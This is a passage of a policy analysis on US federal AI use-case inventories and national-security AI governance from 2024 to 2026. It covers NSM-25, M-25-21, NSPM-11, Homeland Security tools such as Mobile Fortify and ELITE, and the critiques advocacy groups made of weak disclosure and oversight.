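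| Regular reports to Congress and PCLOB | Details of waivers, through existing privacy reports |
| Strictly necessary, time-limited waivers | A one-year limit, with unlimited renewals and fairly broad grounds |
| Outside oversight | None |
| Standards aligned with M-24-10 | Mostly, but notice and appeal only for government staff |
| Bans or tight limits on listed uses | Narrow bans; safeguards for many of the other uses |

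The groups got the most of what they asked for on safeguards and the least on disclosure. Patel thought the protections for high-impact AI were broadly similar to OMB's, and welcomed the added requirement to assess data quality. But almost all of this work would happen "behind closed doors", and outsiders could not tell which rules applied to which programmes.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, wrote in the Just Security collection that NSM-25 did not require any reports to Congress. Toomey added that neither NSM-25 nor the Framework mentioned PCLOB. Both were right about the text, but the Framework required privacy officers to include every waiver, with its scope and justification, in the reports they make to Congress and PCLOB under a 2007 law. Congress and PCLOB would therefore have learned something about waivers, but not about the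 far larger set of high-impact uses that complied with the rules. Patel warned that such reports had often been "sanitized".

EPIC responded the next day in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024). It thought it was important that the rules applied to existing AI, but objected that oversight was mostly within the agencies and that the transparency requirement was "short on details" about what any public report would contain. The first criticism is hard to dispute. The second is fair for the annual oversight reports, because the Framework left their contents largely to the officials writing them, though it did specify the waiver figures.

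CDT reacted similarly. On the day of publication, CDT and the ACLU were among the groups that said the memorandum did not go far enough and relied too heavily on agencies to police themselves, according to Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*. Samir Jain of CDT was also one of ten contributors to a markup of the memorandum in *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, published by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In their summary, the contributors collectively praised the provisions for unclassified reports and criticised the broad definition of national security systems, but it is unclear from the summary which of these views Jain shared.

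Some former national security officials agreed with the advocacy groups about oversight. Deeks wanted agencies to have to justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray". Brianna Rosen, who had also worked at the National Security Council, objected to intelligence agencies running their own waiver process without an outside board.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The memorandum itself named lack of transparency as a risk, and explained that the public might lack information because agencies had to protect classified material. A public description of a tool can help its targets evade it. If an agency revealed that its software flagged certain travel patterns, a terrorist could choose another route. Publishing the conditions in which a face-matching system performs badly could help someone avoid recognition.

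NSM-25 also told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI's demonstrated ability to "extract previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data" might affect decisions about declassification. Blacking out a few lines might no longer make a document safe to release if software could infer the missing details from other records.

Officials also stressed speed. Sullivan warned that the United States risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" if it did not deploy AI faster. An official quoted by SpaceDaily said the country had to "out-compete our adversaries", and another told Defense One (2024) that national-security agencies needed to experiment with AI through pilot projects. In *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that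 adversaries "will not respect guardrails and limits", so the government should keep reviewing its restrictions to make sure they did not hold the country back.

R Street's argument applies mainly to the bans and safeguards. It gives little reason to keep the inventory secret, because an agency can publish a summary of a tool and still use it, although writing the summary takes some staff time. Sullivan also disagreed that safeguards necessarily slow agencies down. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said in a speech quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, arguing that clear assurances of security and trustworthiness would let agencies move faster.

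To address secrecy, the groups' July letter proposed declassification review and unclassified summaries. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared before the memorandum and did not come from EPIC or CDT, gives the fullest version of this argument. It proposed that agencies review their classified inventories, impact assessments and legal memos for release, and write a summary wherever redactions would make a document unintelligible. The main precedent was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some of the government's most secret surveillance. Officials must review the court's significant opinions and release as much as practicable. The published versions typically describe how a surveillance programme works and where agencies broke the rules, with some operational details removed. The Director of National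 Intelligence also publishes yearly statistics on surveillance.

These precedents show that agencies can disclose a good deal about secret programmes, but they don't establish how much agencies could safely disclose about AI. The same article called for public reports to cover error rates, thresholds and data inputs, which may help someone evade a system more than a court's legal reasoning would. The precedents also don't answer the memorandum's concern about AI-assisted analysis, since summaries that are harmless individually might reveal more when combined. The July letter did not specify who would settle a dispute over what an agency could release, and an agency left to review its own files could produce summaries too vague to be useful.

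Secrecy concerns can justify keeping an inventory from the public, but not from the congressional intelligence committees or PCLOB, which routinely handle classified material. It is also hard to see why publishing only totals would be dangerous. The Framework already required agencies to publish how many waivers they had granted, and M-24-10 required the Defense Department to publish totals for its AI outside national security systems. The Framework could also have required agencies to publish the number of high-impact uses without naming any tools.

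## Inventories and national-security rules under the Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

President Trump's first action on AI after returning to office in January 2025 was to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had led to both M-24-10 and NSM-25. The civilian inventories were fairly secure because Congress had required them by law, but the safeguards for risky uses were less secure because they came from OMB and the White House.

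### CDT's requests and its inventory guide

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) defended both the inventories and the national-security rules in March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. It argued mainly from Trump's record, since his 2020 order had created the inventories. It asked the administration to build on them, to test high-risk tools for bias, and to give people notice and a way to appeal when such tools affected them. It also wanted the Justice Department to accept that defendants have a right to know when AI produced a lead or evidence against them.

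CDT was most alarmed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk. Press reports said DOGE was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts, and CDT complained that the public lacked basic information about DOGE's tools and its access to sensitive data. CDT suggested the inventories as one place to disclose this, but the next round, for 2025, does not account for AI deployed through DOGE, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

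On national security, CDT repeated the July 2024 letter's calls for declassification review, reports to Congress and outside oversight. It specified that the review should cover AI inventories, impact assessments and controlling legal memos, and added that senior officials should approve the riskiest uses. It argued that secrecy "can also shield the abuse and misuse of AI systems".

OMB issued M-25-21 three weeks later, and CDT got part of what it wanted on the civilian side. The memo kept the inventories, the public summaries of waivers and most of the safeguards. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. The memo kept a right of appeal for people affected but dropped the requirement to notify them. It also dropped an explicit requirement to check whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds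 Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, later said there was "bipartisan consensus across multiple administrations" about the minimum safeguards. He was unsure whether agencies would apply them, and how outsiders would know if they did.

His August 2025 guide, *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories*, sets out what a more useful inventory would contain. Anex-Ries wrote it for governments at every level, and at least 13 states and two cities had inventory requirements by then. He recommends ten categories of information:

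1. what the system is for, its inputs and outputs, and how the agency trained and tested it, including benchmarks;
2. who developed it, and on what contract terms;
3. which communities it will affect, and how;
4. its level of risk, and how the agency decided on that level;
5. how the agency protects privacy and security;
6. other steps to reduce risk, such as monitoring and appeals;
7. the senior officials responsible;
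8. how often humans check the system, and in what way;
9. the costs and benefits;
10. the plan for pausing or retiring it if something goes wrong.

The fourth item would fill a gap in the federal form, because OMB asks agencies whether a use is high-impact but not why. Anex-Ries also wants agencies to publish plain-language summaries alongside the full data, consult the public before and after publication, and add new systems within a set period, such as 60 days. He warns against listing only high-risk tools, because agencies can then avoid disclosure by rating their tools as lower-risk. California's inventory had reported no high-risk AI, despite press evidence that the state was using some.

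The guide gives no advice on exemptions, including those for national security. It would improve the entries that Homeland Security publishes, but would help little with tools that the department can leave out of its inventory.

### What the 2025 inventory counted

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%.

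The two outlets started from different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757 use cases, which was probably an early count, since the Federation of American Scientists also put the total at just over 1,700 at the end of 2024. OMB accepted late submissions, and by January 23, 2025 its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133. Growth from that more complete figure was 69%.

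Even 69% overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it had begun to include research projects, a spokeswoman told FedScoop. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%. The inventory also includes tools that agencies have retired (about 9%) and many that they are still building or piloting.

Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, and almost half of those belonged to Veterans Affairs. High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the total, down from 16.5% in 2024 under the older categories. Part of the drop is due to NASA, which labelled only one of its uses high-impact.

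Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name to see whether agencies were relabelling tools. Of those with the old label, 175 kept the equivalent new one and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses without the old label gained the new one. This suggests that most agencies classified their existing tools consistently, though the matching could not cover tools that had changed names or were new in 2025.

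Brookings's findings on safeguards were worse, with more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacking some of the required information about managing risk. Agencies may have done this work without reporting it, and when they first published these inventories in January, they still had until April to finish it. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its precautions in 2024, and that the missing detail made her less confident that it was taking them.

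The descriptions in the entries are also short, typically one sentence, as Sanders and Schneier (2026) noted in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. They thought agencies could responsibly run any of the more alarming projects they cited, including a tool to predict misconduct by new prisoners, but complained that a reader could not tell whether an agency was doing so.

### Homeland Security's entries

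Of the departments that publish an inventory, Homeland Security does the work most closely related to the groups' concerns about surveillance and borders. Its January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 active AI uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department labelled 51 of them high-impact. Another 46 were on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but officials decided they did not meet the definition.

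One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from records such as warrants. Homeland Security said ELITE was not high-impact because it only produced addresses, which were not a principal basis for any significant decision. The department also said officers checked each lead before acting. Froude (2026) argued in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that this reliance on human review rests on a fallacy.

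Human review alone doesn't exempt a system from the label, because M-25-21 applies it even when a person makes the final decision. The department's point about addresses is better, since an address is not a reason to deport anyone. But an address can determine which home officers go to, and a wrong one could send them to somebody else's. Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, also cited press reports that ICE agents use ELITE to map potential deportation targets in an area, which seems broader than the use described in the inventory.

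Mobile Fortify is a real counterpart to the hypothetical face-matching tool at a port of entry. ICE agents photograph a person's face or scan fingerprints with a phone app, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) systems look for a match. ICE began using it in May 2025 and labelled it high-impact. Eight months later, its inventory entry showed that ICE had not finished an impact assessment, monitoring protocols or an appeal process.

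By June 2026 ICE had answered the question about monitoring with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes. ICE gave no results or error rate. It also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to CBP. EPIC had asked OMB to require test results in every entry, but OMB did not. As a result, ICE can answer every question on the form about Mobile Fortify without disclosing how often the app misidentifies people.

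Homeland Security posted a revised inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version:

| Tool | Change | What the department disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travellers | No longer high-impact | No reason; deleted its earlier answers about safeguards |
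| Visa database searched with face recognition | No longer high-impact | Said the output was not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE's licence-plate reader | Moved from deployed back to pilot | No reason; deleted its answers about safeguards |
| ICE's live translation | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed | Vendor, risks and safeguards, with a start date of June 2025 |
| Airport screening tool "Answer Engine" | Became high-impact | Safeguards, but called an appeal process "not applicable" |

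Tom Bowman, policy counsel at CDT, gave the department credit for revising the inventory and called the translation entry "what a good disclosure looks like". But the tool had been in use for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. Under the 60-day rule in Anex-Ries's guide, it would have been listed by the end of August 2025. Bowman found the CBP entry the most troubling because the agency had described its safeguards and then removed the description.

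The licence-plate reader's return to pilot status is harder to interpret. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards, so ICE may have made the change to avoid the April deadline, or it may have scaled the tool back. ICE did not explain the change. The deleted answers had all read "in-progress", so readers lost little information. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to tools whose entries had not yet shown the required safeguards. Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on either version.

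In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. But in October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public could not assess the risks of particular systems from what the department had published.

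GAO's finding covered the information in the filing, not whether the tools worked or what effects they had, so it does little to answer the second argument. Like GAO's earlier approval of the Justice Department's inventory, it does not show that the list was complete. EconoTimes reported that Homeland Security's inspector general had earlier found 66 uses that the department listed internally but withheld from the public without formal justification. Under OMB's 2025 rules, agencies no longer have to justify each withholding, so a future auditor would have less basis for faulting the department.

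In October Homeland Security also released a new AI directive that had taken effect in September. It keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on predicting people's future behaviour. But Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. Bowman said a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule, and objected that the officer could waive requirements without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

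A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer can't use the directive to avoid OMB's safeguards or its requirement to publish waivers of them. The department's own bans are less well protected, because OMB doesn't require the department to publish waivers of those bans. This may soon matter in practice, because in September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crimes before they happen. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive.

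### The June 2026 memorandum

These disputes all concern tools that Homeland Security has to list. For AI in national security systems, the Framework's internal rules applied until June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, he blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI and made agencies dependent on single vendors. He rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which included the Framework. That ended the Framework's list of prohibited uses, its internal inventories of high-impact AI and its requirement to publish the number of waivers.

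NSPM-11 has a civil-liberties clause in their place. National-security agencies may not develop or use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must be consistent with the Constitution and privacy laws, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for this. Like two of the Framework's bans, the surveillance ban prohibits only what is already unlawful or unauthorised. NSPM-11 omits the Framework's detailed requirements for testing and risk assessment.

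It left much of the detail to a later policy. Section 3(c) ordered the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and OMB's director to issue that policy on governing AI in these systems within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and be consistent, to the extent appropriate, with civilian rules such as M-25-21.

Section 3(c) is the part of NSPM-11 closest to what EPIC and CDT wanted, since their 2024 letter asked for OMB's civilian rules as the baseline. A policy that followed M-25-21 closely could bring back inventories and safeguards. But section 3(c) does not say who should receive the reports, and it does not require anyone to publish them or the policy. Elsewhere, NSPM-11 refers to publishing two other documents, on AI security and on testing methods.

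Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by the same date. Readers of the public text cannot tell whether the annex would add or loosen limits on agencies.

In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the administration said that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and called civil liberties "non-negotiable". Neither document names a project that the Biden rules had delayed. The fact sheet does mention that in May 2026 the Defense Department agreed with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so it had not prevented a large expansion, although it may have slowed one.

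In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights while giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them. That is a fair description of the memorandum's public text, which states the obligation to protect rights but leaves the method to later policies.

EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to laws protecting the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when these protections also cover many noncitizens. The objection is only partly right, because the clause mentions constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens, and a presidential memorandum cannot remove anyone's constitutional or statutory rights. But the narrower wording appears twice in the instructions to agencies, and could encourage officials to take less care with immigrants and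 foreign travellers, the people most exposed to border and immigration tools.

Two former national-security officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, were more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, saw the memorandum as an attempt to make "speed and safeguards" joint requirements, and pointed to its plans for standard testing methods and a test range. He thought it left open who decides which surveillance is lawful, and wanted Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law.

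Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, found "more continuity than change" in the policy and approved of making commanders accountable. He doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out, and he too wanted Congress to oversee it. His point about continuity is reasonable for military command, his main subject, but much less true of record-keeping and disclosure. The Framework had specific requirements in those areas, while NSPM-11 leaves the requirements to a later policy.

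Neither NSPM-11 nor its fact sheet mentions PCLOB, which the 2024 letter had proposed strengthening. The rescission also ended the Framework's requirement to report waivers to the board. Trump had already dismissed three of the board's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum and much less able to act on such reports.
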